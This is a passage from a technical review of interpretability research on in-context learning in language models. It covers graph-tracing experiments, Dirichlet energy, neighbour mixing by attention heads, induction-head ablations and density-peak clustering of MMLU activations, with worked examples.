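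Even then, at layer 21, the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth principal components. The first two still showed the usual order of the week, so the prompt had added a second arrangement without erasing the first.

### Measuring the fit with Dirichlet energy

A plot can suggest a grid to someone who expects one, so Park and colleagues also used a numerical measure. The Dirichlet energy of a set of class means is

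E(H) = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where H is the matrix with one class mean per row, hᵢ is the class mean of word i, and the sum covers all pairs of words that are neighbours on the graph. Suppose that three words form a line, "lamp" to "river" to "cloud", and that each activation is a single number. With values of 0, 1 and 2 in that order, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2. With values of 0, 2 and 1, it is 4 + 1 = 5, because "lamp" and "river" are now farther apart.

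Energy also falls if all the activations shrink or become the same. Lepori and colleagues therefore divide it by the summed squared distance over all pairs of words, neighbours or not. That sum is 6 for both arrangements in the example, so the normalised energies are 0.33 and 0.83. Lepori and colleagues also measure the correlation between two words' distance in activation space and the number of steps between them on the graph. This includes distant pairs, which the energy alone ignores.

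In Llama-3.1-8B, the energy fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. The same order of events occurred in four other models. In the weekday experiment, the energy for the new ring fell in the third and fourth components, where the ring was visible. Park and colleagues conclude that the model first learns the graph's structure, which allows it to make valid predictions. The timing is compatible with that, but it would look the same if one process produced the layout and a separate, slower one produced the predictions.

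### From low energy to a drawing of the graph

Park and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects Dirichlet energy to PCA. It concerns patterns that assign one number to each word, scaled so that the squares of the numbers add up to one. The pattern with the lowest energy, z⁽¹⁾, gives every word the same number and has zero energy. The next, z⁽²⁾, has the lowest energy of all patterns at right angles to z⁽¹⁾, and z⁽³⁾ has the lowest energy of those at right angles to both. Mathematicians have long used z⁽²⁾ and z⁽³⁾ as coordinates for drawing graphs, a method called spectral embedding. It draws a ring as a circle and a square grid as a slightly curved grid.

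According to the theorem, if the class means have the lowest possible energy and their leading singular values cannot fall below certain sizes, then the first principal component is z⁽²⁾ and the second is z⁽³⁾. The proof has four main steps:

1. Use the singular value decomposition to write H as a sum of patterns u₁, u₂, … over the words, each with a strength σₖ and its own direction in activation space.
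2. Substitute this into the energy, which splits into E(H) = Σₖ σₖ² E(uₖ).
3. Set each leading strength to its minimum, ε₁ > ε₂ > …, and the rest to zero. The total is then lowest when the strongest pattern is the one with the least energy, the second strongest is the one with the next least, and so on.
4. Centre the data, as PCA does. This removes the constant pattern z⁽¹⁾, so the components begin with z⁽²⁾.

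Without the minimum strengths, the energy would be lowest when all the words had the same activation, and a plot would show them all at a single point.

Park and colleagues compared the measured components with the predicted patterns using cosine similarity, ignoring sign:

| Graph | First component and z⁽²⁾ | Second component and z⁽³⁾ |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.950 | 0.954 |
| Ring | 0.942 | 0.930 |
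| Hexagonal lattice | 0.745 | 0.755 |

The squared cosine is the share of one pattern that the other accounts for, about 90% for the grid and 56% for the hexagonal lattice. Two random patterns over 16 words would typically have a cosine of about 0.2, so the grid result is far above chance. The ring result may somewhat overstate the match, because Park and colleagues took it from layer 10, where the ring was visible, while the grid and lattice results came from the last layer.

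Park and colleagues present energy minimisation as a hypothesis, supported by the falling energy and the match with spectral embeddings, but these results do not show that the model minimises the energy. The theorem describes what PCA would return if it did, and any other process that favours smooth patterns, in which neighbours have similar values, would produce much the same components. In a preliminary test, moving activations along the components also changed the model's predictions, but this is not evidence about how the layout formed.

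Park and colleagues propose a similar idea for the sudden rise in accuracy. Accuracy improved slowly at first and then much faster, and the turning point came later for larger graphs, growing roughly as a power of the number of words. They compare this to percolation, in which adding random links to isolated points suddenly joins most of them into one piece, but they call the analogy loose. It fits the ring prompts better than the grid prompts, because the random pairs in a ring prompt can start as separate fragments, while a grid prompt follows a single walk, whose links always form one connected piece.

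### Copying as an alternative

A model could also trace a graph without representing the whole graph, by using an induction circuit to copy earlier transitions. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, then "bird" is a valid answer whenever "apple" appears again.

Park and colleagues considered copying and rejected it. They assumed that a copier would be fully accurate once the current word had appeared before and would score zero until then. If each of n words is equally likely at every step, the chance that a given word has appeared within l steps is

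1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l.

For a ring of 50 words, this is 64% after 50 steps and 98% after 200. Llama's slow start and later acceleration fit neither this curve nor a similar one that required two earlier appearances.

The comparison rules out a perfect copier, but real induction heads spread their attention over many positions and may need several repetitions before they copy reliably. On hexagonal lattices, Llama's accuracy was generally below both curves, which an imperfect copier could also explain. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses such a baseline more cautiously, only to mark when copying becomes possible.

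Arditi tested copying more directly by disabling attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The first step was to run the model on random sequences of 32 tokens, each repeated once, and rank all 1,024 heads twice, by how closely they behaved like previous-token heads and like induction heads. Arditi then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero during graph tracing:

| Heads disabled | Approximate accuracy |
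|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads outside both top groups | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Removing random heads reduced accuracy only slightly, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the larger losses from removing the top heads. Accuracy still rose with prompt length without the top induction heads, probably because other heads take over part of their function. When the top previous-token heads were removed instead, accuracy stopped improving as the prompt grew.

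Disabling the top 32 induction heads lowered accuracy to about 0.40 but did not remove the layout, whereas disabling the top 32 previous-token heads did. The model can therefore have a clear grid in its activations and still follow the grid poorly in its predictions. It is harder to tell whether the model could follow the grid well without the layout. Induction heads depend on the output of previous-token heads, so disabling the previous-token heads removes the layout and breaks the copying mechanism at the same time. The low accuracy in that case is therefore not evidence that the layout was useful.

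Arditi concludes that induction circuits solve the task and that the grid is a byproduct of their first step. The ablations support the first claim well for the 4 by 4 grid, but the second needs an explanation of how attending to the previous word could produce a grid.

### How mixing with neighbours produces a ring

In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour on the graph, so previous-token heads add information from a neighbour to each word's activation. Over many occurrences, the class mean for a word therefore contains the word itself plus roughly the average of its neighbours.

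Arditi tested this idea without a language model by giving each of the 16 grid words a random vector of 4,096 numbers. PCA on these vectors showed no structure. When Arditi added the average of its neighbours' vectors to each vector, PCA showed a clear 4 by 4 grid.

A ring makes it possible to see why. Suppose there are 10 words, numbered around the ring, with random vectors e₀, …, e₉ of equal length. One round of mixing gives

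ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (eᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ₊₁)/2.

Consider the pattern that assigns cos(2πki/10) to word i, which rises and falls k times around the ring. At any word, the average of the two neighbouring values is the word's own value multiplied by cos(2πk/10). Mixing therefore multiplies the whole pattern by

1 + cos(2πk/10).

For k = 1, neighbouring values are nearly the same, so adding to each value the average of its neighbours almost doubles the pattern. For k = 5, the values alternate between 1 and −1, so adding that average makes every value zero.

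Before mixing, random vectors have about the same variance along every pattern, so the variance along each pattern after mixing is proportional to the square of its factor. Each k from 1 to 4 has two patterns, a cosine and a sine, while k = 5 has one. The centring step in PCA removes the constant pattern, k = 0.

| k | Factor | Variance of each pattern | Share of total variance for this k |
|---|---|---|---|
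| 1 | 1.81 | 3.27 | 59.5% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.71 | 31.2% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 8.7% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The first two components are the cosine and sine for k = 1, and together they account for about 60% of the variance. Plotting one against the other puts the 10 words on a circle in the order of the ring. Without mixing, the nine patterns have equal variance, so any two components account for about 22% and their directions are arbitrary.

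Mixing also lowers the Dirichlet energy. If each random vector has a squared length of 1, two neighbours start at a squared distance of 2, since random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. After mixing, the difference between words i and i + 1 is

(eᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ − eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ₊₂)/2

which has a squared length of 4 × 1/4 = 1. One round of mixing therefore halves the energy, although nothing in the calculation searches for a minimum. It also produces the components that Park and colleagues' theorem predicts for an energy minimiser. Neither the falling energy nor the match with spectral embeddings can distinguish the two explanations.

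Mixing may also account for the weekday result. Unlike random vectors, the vectors for the days start out with a large circle in the ordinary order. Suppose the new ring links every second day, from Monday to Wednesday to Friday. The same calculation for seven words multiplies the ordinary circle by 0.78 and the new one by 1.62, so the new circle's variance grows by a factor of about 4.4 relative to the old one's. If the old circle began with more than 4.4 times the variance of the new one, it would keep the first two components. The new order would then appear in the third and fourth, as Park and colleagues observed.

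Arditi also looked for mixing in individual activations. The activation for "math" tended to lie between the averages for "math" and "plane" when the word followed "plane", and towards "egg" when it followed "egg". The other word pairs showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that activations carry information about the previous word as well as the current one, although the plot shows only two of their 4,096 dimensions.

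The toy model is much simpler than a transformer, as Arditi acknowledges. A real attention head applies a linear map to the previous word's activation before adding it. This map keeps at most as many dimensions as the head has, 128 in this model, and the result passes through many more heads and MLPs. In the ring calculation, weakening the mixing by lowering the neighbour weight from 1 to 0.2 leaves the same two components first but reduces their share from 60% to 31%. Existing similarities between word vectors could then easily hide them.

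Timing is a more serious problem for the explanation. Previous-token heads work from the beginning of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after hundreds of words. Park and colleagues used the same 50-token window throughout, so the number of words in each average cannot explain the delay. Something about the activations must change as the context grows.

### Repeated mixing across layers

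In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer a more general theory. Yang and Tanaka had also worked on the original study, but here they argue that falling energy is a consequence of the process, not its cause. In their account, attention repeatedly averages over related words, both within a layer and from one layer to the next.

They assume that every attention layer combines four kinds of attention: to earlier copies of the same word, to its neighbours on the graph, to all words, and to the first token of the prompt. With a long enough prompt, they prove that all the activations for a word at a given layer approach a single vector, at a distance that shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the position. If zₓ is this vector for word x, the next attention layer turns it into

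z′ₓ = ρ_A zₓ + ρ_B (average over the neighbours of x) + ρ_O (average over all words) + ρ_T (vector at the first token)

where the four weights add up to one. The last two terms are the same for every word, so centring removes them. The first two are a form of neighbour mixing, which the model repeats at each layer.

Continuing the 10-word ring shows what repetition does. The table gives the energy per unit of variance, as a percentage of its value before mixing:

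| Rounds of mixing | Variance in the first two components | Energy per unit of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 100% |
| 1 | 60% | 41% |
| 2 | 77% | 28% |
| 3 | 87% | 23% |
| No limit | 100% | 17% |

Smooth patterns come to dominate because each round strengthens them relative to the others. The energy levels off at 17% because even the smoothest pattern that can distinguish the words differs a little between neighbours. Yang and colleagues give this as the reason Park and colleagues saw the energy fall without reaching zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues found that the overall energy decreased across layers while the energy along the smoothest patterns increased, as their theory predicts when the total size of the activations is held fixed.

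Repeated mixing would also suppress the words' original meanings. Words with similar meanings are not usually neighbours on a random graph, so much of the information about meaning varies unevenly between neighbours, and averaging weakens it.

Park and colleagues attributed the grid's compressed edges to how often the walk visits each word. Yang and colleagues agree that frequency matters, but in their theory it acts through attention, which gives more weight to words that occur more often. For example, a side word next to a corner of the grid has three neighbours, which are the corner, the next side word and an inner word. The walk visits these in the proportions 2 : 3 : 4, so an average weighted by frequency gives the inner word 4/9 of the weight instead of 1/3, which pulls the side word towards the centre. Yang and colleagues' predicted layout includes this effect and closely resembled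 the measured one.

In another test, they replaced 1% of the steps in the walk with jumps to random words. As the prompt grew, the model predicted fewer and fewer invalid steps, until it predicted almost none. They take this to confirm that the model filters out uneven patterns. An induction circuit would do the same if it predicted the most common successors of a word, because random jumps are rare and seldom repeat, so this test does not favour their theory over copying.

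The theory depends heavily on its assumptions about attention. Yang and colleagues do not derive these from the model's weights, and their main theorem applies in the limit where first the prompt length and then the number of layers go to infinity. To check the assumptions, they report that more than 72% of the attention weight in Llama goes to copies of the current word, its neighbours in the graph or the first token. This is weaker support than it sounds, because attention to the first token cannot create a graph layout, and on a 4 by 4 grid, a head that attended equally to every position would already give about a quarter of its weight to copies and neighbours.

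Arditi's results also conflict with the theory of Yang and colleagues, which assumes that neighbour attention spreads over all of a word's neighbours in proportion to their frequency. A previous-token head instead attends to the neighbour that came just before. Even after 1,400 words, activations for the same word formed separate clusters according to the previous word, though the theory predicts they should approach a single vector. Induction heads spread their attention more like the theory requires, but disabling the top 32 left the grid in place.

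Yang and colleagues' theory is still the best explanation of why the grid sharpens with context and depth, and Arditi's experiments provide better evidence about which heads the grid depends on. Neither fully explains the delay. Averages over more occurrences are less noisy, which should help, but no one has shown that the noise in those heads falls at a rate that would explain the delay.

### The location of the layout

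If the model had a general-purpose map for grids, it might place any set of 16 words in the same few dimensions. Ransome (2026) tested this in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* while repeating the graph-tracing experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. Ransome averaged over the latest four occurrences of each word instead of using a fixed window. Several new graphs also produced recognisable layouts, including one that seemed to need three dimensions.

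For the 4 by 4 grid, Ransome measured how much the plane spanned by the first two components differed across 10 runs. The planes were very similar when the same words were in the same places. They were almost unrelated when the words were different, and barely aligned when the words were the same but their places on the grid had changed. Ransome had not expected this last result.

Neighbour mixing predicts this. In the ring calculation, the first component points approximately along

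Σᵢ cos(2πi/10) eᵢ

which is a sum of the words' own vectors, weighted by their places on the ring. Changing the words changes the vectors, and moving the words changes the weights, so either gives a new direction. The result counts against a fixed map that the model reuses for every grid, although such a map could exist in dimensions outside the first two components.

Ransome also disabled the top 32 "copy heads", which reduced accuracy to 28%. These are probably Arditi's previous-token heads, since the accuracies for the top two and the top 32 are close to Arditi's. Ransome says Arditi found that disabling induction heads destroys the layout, but only disabling the previous-token heads did that. Removing the layout's directions also lowered accuracy in Ransome's tests, so later layers may make some use of the layout even if mixing produced it. Calling the layout a "byproduct" can obscure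 that possibility.

### Two graphs and unseen links

The accounts might differ more clearly when a prompt contains two graphs. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that alternated between 100-token stretches of walks on a 4 by 4 grid and on a 16-word ring. In one version, both graphs used the same 16 words. When each graph took up half the prompt, PCA showed the grid and the ring in orthogonal subspaces. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that an induction circuit would instead produce a single blend of the two, and that the model must therefore represent each graph as a whole.

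The ring calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose one ring links the 10 words in numerical order and a second links every third word, in the order 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. If each ring supplies half the text, mixing multiplies pattern k by

1 + [cos(2πk/10) + cos(6πk/10)]/2.

The factor is 1.25 for k = 1 and k = 3, 0.75 for k = 2 and k = 4, and 0 for k = 5. Plotting the two patterns for k = 1 against each other gives the first ring, and doing the same for k = 3 gives the second. These pairs are at right angles to each other, and each accounts for about 37% of the variance. If slightly more of the text came from one ring, PCA would show the two rings on separate pairs of components. Simple averaging can therefore keep two graphs separate. This example is especially symmetrical, and a grid combined with a ring would separate less cleanly, but the observation alone does not rule out mixing.

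Their energy measurements do not help much either. They report that the ring's layout became clearer as prompts grew from short to 1,400 tokens, while its normalised energy went from 0.785 to 0.828, with an uncertainty of 0.076. A closer match to the ring should have lowered the energy. They also found that the grid needed a longer prompt when more of the text came from the ring. They take this as competition between two hypotheses in the model, but a copier would also need a longer prompt, because less of the text would come from the grid.

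Transitions that never appear in the prompt are a better test of copying, because an induction circuit that matches exact words has nothing to retrieve for them. In the harder grid task that Hosseini and colleagues used, Gemma-2-27B favoured valid words even for withheld transitions. Induction heads that copy by meaning could still explain this result, because the prompt contained transitions between other words from the same two positions, and the heads could have treated the four related words at each position as near-equivalents. Ruling this out would require withholding every transition between two neighbouring positions and checking whether the model infers the missing link from the rest of the grid.

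## Grouping activations into clusters

In graph tracing, researchers choose the graph, so they know which arrangement of activations to look for. Ordinary questions have no known arrangement, so researchers can instead use a clustering algorithm, which sorts activations into groups without using labels. They then check whether the groups match something meaningful, such as the subject of a question or its answer. The result depends on how the algorithm defines a cluster.

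### K-means and hierarchical clustering

K-means requires the researcher to choose the number of clusters in advance. It places that many centres among the activations, assigns each activation to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the mean of its assigned activations. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each round lowers the summed squared distance between activations and their centres, so k-means favours compact, round clusters of similar size.

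Activations often do not have that shape. Suppose that zero-shot activations are spread evenly between −10 and 10 along one coordinate because the questions differ, and that few-shot activations are spread the same way but sit 4 higher on a second coordinate. The two conditions then form parallel lines with a clear gap between them. Putting each line in its own cluster would give an average squared distance to the cluster centre of 33.3, while cutting both lines in the middle would give 12.3. K-means minimizes this distance, so with two clusters it would group the activations by question and fail to separate zero-shot from few-shot activations, hiding the effect of the in-context examples.

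Hierarchical clustering starts with every activation in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. The merges form a tree called a dendrogram, which the researcher cuts at some height to get a particular number of clusters. The shapes the method can find depend on how it measures the distance between clusters. Single linkage uses the distance between their two closest members, so it can follow a long or curved group and would separate the two lines. But a short chain of stray activations between the lines would join them. Average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs of members, one from each cluster. It is less sensitive to stray activations but tends to produce compact clusters, as k-means does.

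### Density peaks

Density-peak clustering defines a cluster as a dense region of activations separated from other dense regions by sparser ones. It does not assume that clusters are round or that there is a fixed number of them. In the original version, the user picks the peaks from a plot. *DADApy* (2022), a paper on software for such analyses, describes this step as an obvious source of errors. The version in *Automatic topography of high-dimensional data sets by non-parametric Density Peak clustering* (d'Errico, Facco and colleagues, 2018) replaces the user's choice with a statistical test.

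The main study of in-context learning to use this method is *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models*, by Doimo, Serra and colleagues. At each layer, they took these steps:

1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension d of the activations, here from the ratio of the distances to each activation's 16th and 32nd nearest neighbours.
2. Estimate the density at each activation as ρ = k/(N V), where N is the number of activations, k is 16, and V is the volume of a d-dimensional ball that just reaches the 16th neighbour.
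3. Mark an activation as a peak if it is denser than all its 16 nearest neighbours and is not itself among the 16 nearest neighbours of a denser activation.
4. Give every other activation the same cluster as its nearest neighbour of higher density, so that each one leads uphill to a peak.
5. Find the border between each pair of touching clusters. The densest activation on the border is the saddle point, like the lowest pass between two mountains.
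6. Merge a cluster with its neighbour if its peak is not significantly denser than the saddle point between them.
7. Build a dendrogram by joining first the clusters with the densest saddle points between them.

The first step matters because volume grows faster with radius in higher dimensions. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by about 1,000 in 10 dimensions, and by a number with more than 1,200 digits in 4,096 dimensions. If the activations lie near a 10-dimensional surface, using all 4,096 coordinates would make small differences in distance look like enormous differences in density.

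The test in step 6 is needed because a finite sample always has some accidental crowding. d'Errico and colleagues merge cluster c into its neighbour c′ if

log ρ_c − log ρ_cc′ < Z (ε_c + ε_cc′)

where ρ_c is the density at the peak, ρ_cc′ is the density at the saddle point, and the two ε terms are the errors in the logarithms. The researcher chooses Z, which sets how much evidence a peak needs.

For example, suppose three peaks A, B and C have log densities of 5.0, 4.6 and 3.0. The saddle between A and B is at 3.2, and the one between B and C is at 2.6. Each log density has an error of 0.25, roughly what counting 16 neighbours would give. With Z = 1.6, the default that Doimo and colleagues used, a peak must be at least 0.8 above the saddle, or about 2.2 times as dense. B is 1.4 above its saddle with A and stays separate, while C is only 0.4 above its saddle with B and merges into B. With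 Z = 4, the required height is 2.0, so all three become one cluster. With Z = 0, all three remain separate, and the dendrogram joins A and B before adding C.

d'Errico and colleagues tested the method on points forming two intertwined spirals, a shape that k-means would cut into pieces. It recovered the spirals best with Z = 3 and split them into more clusters at lower values. On 60,000 images of handwritten digits, it mostly separated the digits, but one cluster mixed ones, twos and sevens and another mixed fours and nines.

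An error in the estimated intrinsic dimension, d, can change the number of clusters. The rise in log density from saddle to peak equals d times the logarithm of the ratio of the saddle's radius to the peak's. If the radius is 10% larger at the saddle, the rise is 0.95 when d is 10, which would pass the test above, but 0.48 when d is 5, which would not. The density itself is also harder to estimate in high dimensions. Doimo and colleagues cite evidence that estimates are reliable up to about 15 to 20 dimensions, and the activations they studied had intrinsic dimensions between 4 and 22.

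### Clustering after t-SNE or UMAP

Clustering activations after projecting them with t-SNE or UMAP is risky because these methods distort the distances and densities that clustering algorithms rely on.

If a continuous cloud of activations happens to have a slightly sparse strip running through it, few neighbour links cross the strip. The map can then widen the strip into an empty gap, and a density-based algorithm would find two well-separated clusters. A significance test would not help, because it would compare the density peaks with a valley that the map had created.

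A map can also split a single group because some shapes do not fit on a plane. Activations spread evenly over the surface of a sphere form one connected group, but flattening the sphere means either tearing it or pressing opposite sides together. Tearing can move close neighbours to opposite edges of the map and into different clusters, while pressing can put distant activations in the same cluster.

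More dimensions make the problem worse. On a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another, while 57 equally distant groups need 56 dimensions. Any flat map of such groups must make some look closer together than others. d'Errico and colleagues note that two or three PCA coordinates inevitably lose information about data with an intrinsic dimension of 10. It is safer to cluster the activations in their original space and use the map only to display the clusters in different colours.

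### The adjusted Rand index

To compare clusters with known labels, researchers often use the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It considers every pair of prompts and asks whether the clusters and the labels agree about that pair, either by putting both prompts in the same group or by separating them. It then corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

ARI = (agreements − expected agreements) / (all pairs − expected agreements).

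Suppose there are eight prompts, four about chemistry and four about law. The algorithm puts the four chemistry prompts in one cluster, three of the law prompts in a second cluster, and the last law prompt in a cluster by itself. There are 28 pairs:

| Pairs of prompts | Same cluster | Different clusters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Different subjects | 0 | 16 | 16 |
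| Total | 9 | 19 | 28 |

The clusters and subjects agree on 9 + 16 = 25 pairs. If the prompts were shuffled at random among clusters of the same sizes, the expected number of agreements would be (12 × 9 + 16 × 19)/28, or about 14.7. The ARI is therefore (25 − 14.7)/(28 − 14.7) = 0.77.

No cluster in this example mixes subjects, but the ARI is below 1 because one subject is split. If the algorithm had produced four clusters, each with two prompts from the same subject, the ARI would be only 0.36. It would be 0 if all eight prompts were in one cluster. The ARI is high only when each cluster contains one subject and each subject's prompts stay together, so a low ARI may mean only that the algorithm grouped the prompts more finely or coarsely than the labels do.

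### Subject clusters in early layers

Doimo and colleagues took up to 200 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, for a total of 9,181. They gave these to six open models (Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Mistral 7B) with zero, one, two or five worked examples. They also fine-tuned each model on up to 1,439 other MMLU questions and tested it without examples. In every case, they clustered the activations at the last token of the prompt.

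In Llama-3-8B, the highest ARI between clusters and subjects at any layer rose from below 0.27 with no examples to 0.82 with five. At layer 4, more than 80% of the prompts in 75 of the 77 clusters came from a single subject. In the first half of the network, prompts with examples formed 60 to 70 clusters, close to the number of subjects, while prompts without examples formed fewer than 40. Agreement also peaked earlier with five examples, in a single sharp peak at about layer 3, whereas without examples it stayed near its highest value until layer 13.

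The dendrogram for the five-shot prompts placed related subjects near each other, such as medicine and biology, philosophy and moral disputes, and machine learning and computer science. Zero-shot clusters from the same broad field also tended to be close together, but many of them mixed several subjects.

These results do not depend much on the significance threshold. Doimo and colleagues repeated the analysis of Llama-3-8B with other values of Z, at the layer where each condition matched the subjects best:

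| Z | Zero-shot: clusters | Zero-shot: ARI | Five-shot: clusters | Five-shot: ARI | Fine-tuned: clusters | Fine-tuned: ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0.28 | 110 | 0.72 | 69 | 0.35 |
| 1.6 | 34 | 0.15 | 77 | 0.82 | 34 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.02 | 57 | 0.81 | 17 | 0.05 |

With Z = 4, the five-shot prompts still formed 57 clusters, while one zero-shot cluster mixed 47 subjects. Few-shot activations therefore have much deeper valleys between subjects, and a strict test alone does not explain the low zero-shot ARI.

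However, the score may not cover all the prompts. The method labels activations in sparse regions as "halo" points, whose cluster is uncertain. In the early layers of Llama-3-8B, only about 60% of five-shot activations and 20% of zero-shot ones were outside the halo. According to an appendix caption, the algorithm discards halo points. If the ARI also excludes them, it covers a much smaller and perhaps easier part of the zero-shot data.

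Without examples, the more accurate models tended to have clearer subject clusters. The ARI was about 0.25 in the two Llama 3 models and below 0.18 in the models that answered less than 56% of the questions correctly. With five examples, this pattern no longer held. The table gives the five-shot ARI from the appendix of the study and the accuracy on the full MMLU test set:

| Model | Zero-shot accuracy | Five-shot accuracy | Five-shot ARI with subjects |
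|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 37.5% | 45.9% | 0.76 |
| Llama-2-13B | 52.0% | 54.8% | 0.64 |
| Llama-2-70B | 65.5% | 68.8% | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.9% | 62.1% | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.1% | 65.1% | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.0% | 78.5% | 0.65 |

The values in the main text are somewhat higher for Llama-3-70B (0.72) and Mistral (0.63). With either set of values, the least accurate model has clearer subject clusters than the most accurate one. In Llama-3-8B, adding five examples to the prompt more than tripled the ARI but raised accuracy by only 3 percentage points. Whatever makes the clusters so much clearer in five-shot prompts seems to have little to do with how well the model answers.

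### Text shared within a subject

A simpler explanation for the clusters may be that prompts on the same subject share the same worked examples. Doimo and colleagues took these examples from a part of MMLU that has exactly five questions per subject, and matched them to the subject of the test question. All five-shot prompts about abstract algebra therefore contain the same five examples, though not always in the same order, and prompts about law contain a different five.

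The amount of shared text also rises with the number of shots. If the examples are chosen at random from the five available, two one-shot prompts from the same subject contain the same example 20% of the time. Two-shot prompts share at least one example 70% of the time, and five-shot prompts share all five. The ARI also rose with the number of shots, as it would if shared text caused the increase.

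The five examples shared by every prompt in a subject could produce the clusters even if the model did not represent the subjects. Suppose the activation at the last token is the sum of a vector for the test question and a vector drawn at random for each set of five examples. The examples would then shift all activations within a subject by the same vector, and would shift different subjects in different directions. If these shifts were large compared with the differences between questions, the activations would form 57 nearly perfect clusters.

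The dendrogram doesn't rule this out. Worked examples about chemistry and physics use similar words and symbols, so they should produce similar shifts in a real model. Related subjects would then be close together for the same reason that prompts within a subject are.

Prompts may also share a subject heading. The paper's conference slides show a two-shot prompt that opens with a line introducing questions "about abstract algebra". This line could help explain why the clusters became clearer with more shots only if the zero-shot prompts lacked it, in which case the examples were not the only thing that changed.

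The depth at which the clusters appear also suggests that they reflect the text of the prompt. They are clearest at about layer 3 of 32, whereas task vectors tend to work best in the middle layers. By layer 3, attention heads could already have collected information about the words in the prompt, but the model has probably done little to answer the question.

However, shared text probably does not fully explain the clusters. Zero-shot prompts share no worked examples, and their clusters still matched the subjects better than chance. The number of clusters in the five-shot condition also fell to between 10 and 20 after layer 16, although the prompts still shared the same text. Later layers evidently reduce the effect of the shared text or replace it with something else.

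The appendix has no control that separates these explanations. Doimo and colleagues repeated the analysis on about 6,700 questions from other datasets, mostly in science and engineering, and again found an ARI above 0.8 between the clusters and the subjects. The result is therefore not specific to MMLU, but this analysis does not test whether the clusters would remain if the examples came from another subject.

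A researcher could test this fairly easily by giving half the chemistry questions worked examples about law, and half the law questions worked examples about chemistry. If the clusters followed the examples instead of the test questions, shared text would be the better explanation. The researcher could also draw from a larger pool of examples, so that prompts about chemistry still contain chemistry examples but no two prompts share one. If the clusters remained, they could still reflect vocabulary, but not repeated passages.

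The results so far show that five examples from the same subject make the activations for that subject more alike, but not that in-context learning in general organises activations by meaning. The comparison with fine-tuning in the early layers has the same weakness, because the fine-tuned models received no examples. Their subject clusters resembled those of the original models given the same zero-shot prompts. A fairer comparison would give the fine-tuned models the five examples too.

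### The change in the middle of the network

Several measurements, including the intrinsic dimension, changed together around the middle of Llama-3-8B. The intrinsic dimension rose from 2.5 after the first attention layer to a peak near layer 16, then fell sharply over the next three layers. The peak was 14 for zero-shot prompts, 16.5 for five-shot prompts and 21 for the fine-tuned model. In later layers, the dimension kept falling for few-shot prompts but rose again for zero-shot prompts, whether or not the model was fine-tuned.

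The number of clusters and the share of activations outside the halo fell at about the same depth. Doimo and colleagues interpret this as a transition from layers that represent a question's subject to layers that choose an answer. This reading is reasonable because the model has to narrow many subjects down to four answer letters. The change in clusters appeared in all six models, but the peak in dimension was less distinct in Llama 2 and absent in its 7-billion-parameter version. The density estimates are least reliable at the peak, because the dimension there is at or near the method's upper limit.

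Training length may partly explain why Janapati and Ji, unlike Doimo and colleagues, found a lower dimension after fine-tuning than with in-context examples. In Janapati and Ji's study, the dimension sometimes fell early in fine-tuning but generally rose later. Doimo and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for six passes through the data, until it answered 94.8% of the training questions correctly.

Fine-tuning changed the later layers most. Doimo and colleagues measured what share of each activation's nearest neighbours stayed the same after fine-tuning. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral, this share fell from about 0.5 to 0.3 between layers 13 and 17.

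### Clusters and answers in late layers

In the smaller models, few-shot prompting and fine-tuning did not produce similar clusters near the output. One might expect similar clusters if both methods led to the same answers in the same way. The next table compares the clusters in the later layers with the four answer letters. The last column is my estimate of what the ARI would be if the clusters exactly matched the letters the model chose, assuming the four letters are equally common and errors are spread evenly across the three wrong ones.

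| Model | Condition | Accuracy | ARI with answers | ARI if clusters matched the model's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Five-shot | 65.1% | Below 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fine-tuned | 64.8% | About 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Mistral-7B | Five-shot | 62.1% | Below 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuned | 59.9% | About 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3-70B | Five-shot | 78.5% | 0.35 to 0.40 | 0.51 |
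| Llama-3-70B | Fine-tuned | 79.0% | About 0.45 | 0.52 |

An ARI of 0.25 is close to the most one could expect from a model that gets a third of the questions wrong, assuming the labels are the correct answers. The main text implies that they are, although an appendix caption describes them as the model's own predictions. If the main text is right, the activations of the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B seem to form clusters that largely correspond to the letters it outputs.

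With five examples, the same model was just as accurate, but its clusters barely matched the answers. A single cluster contained 70% of the activations in the last layers. This is the study's most important result for using clusters to explain behaviour, because it shows that a model can answer equally well whether or not its activations cluster by answer.

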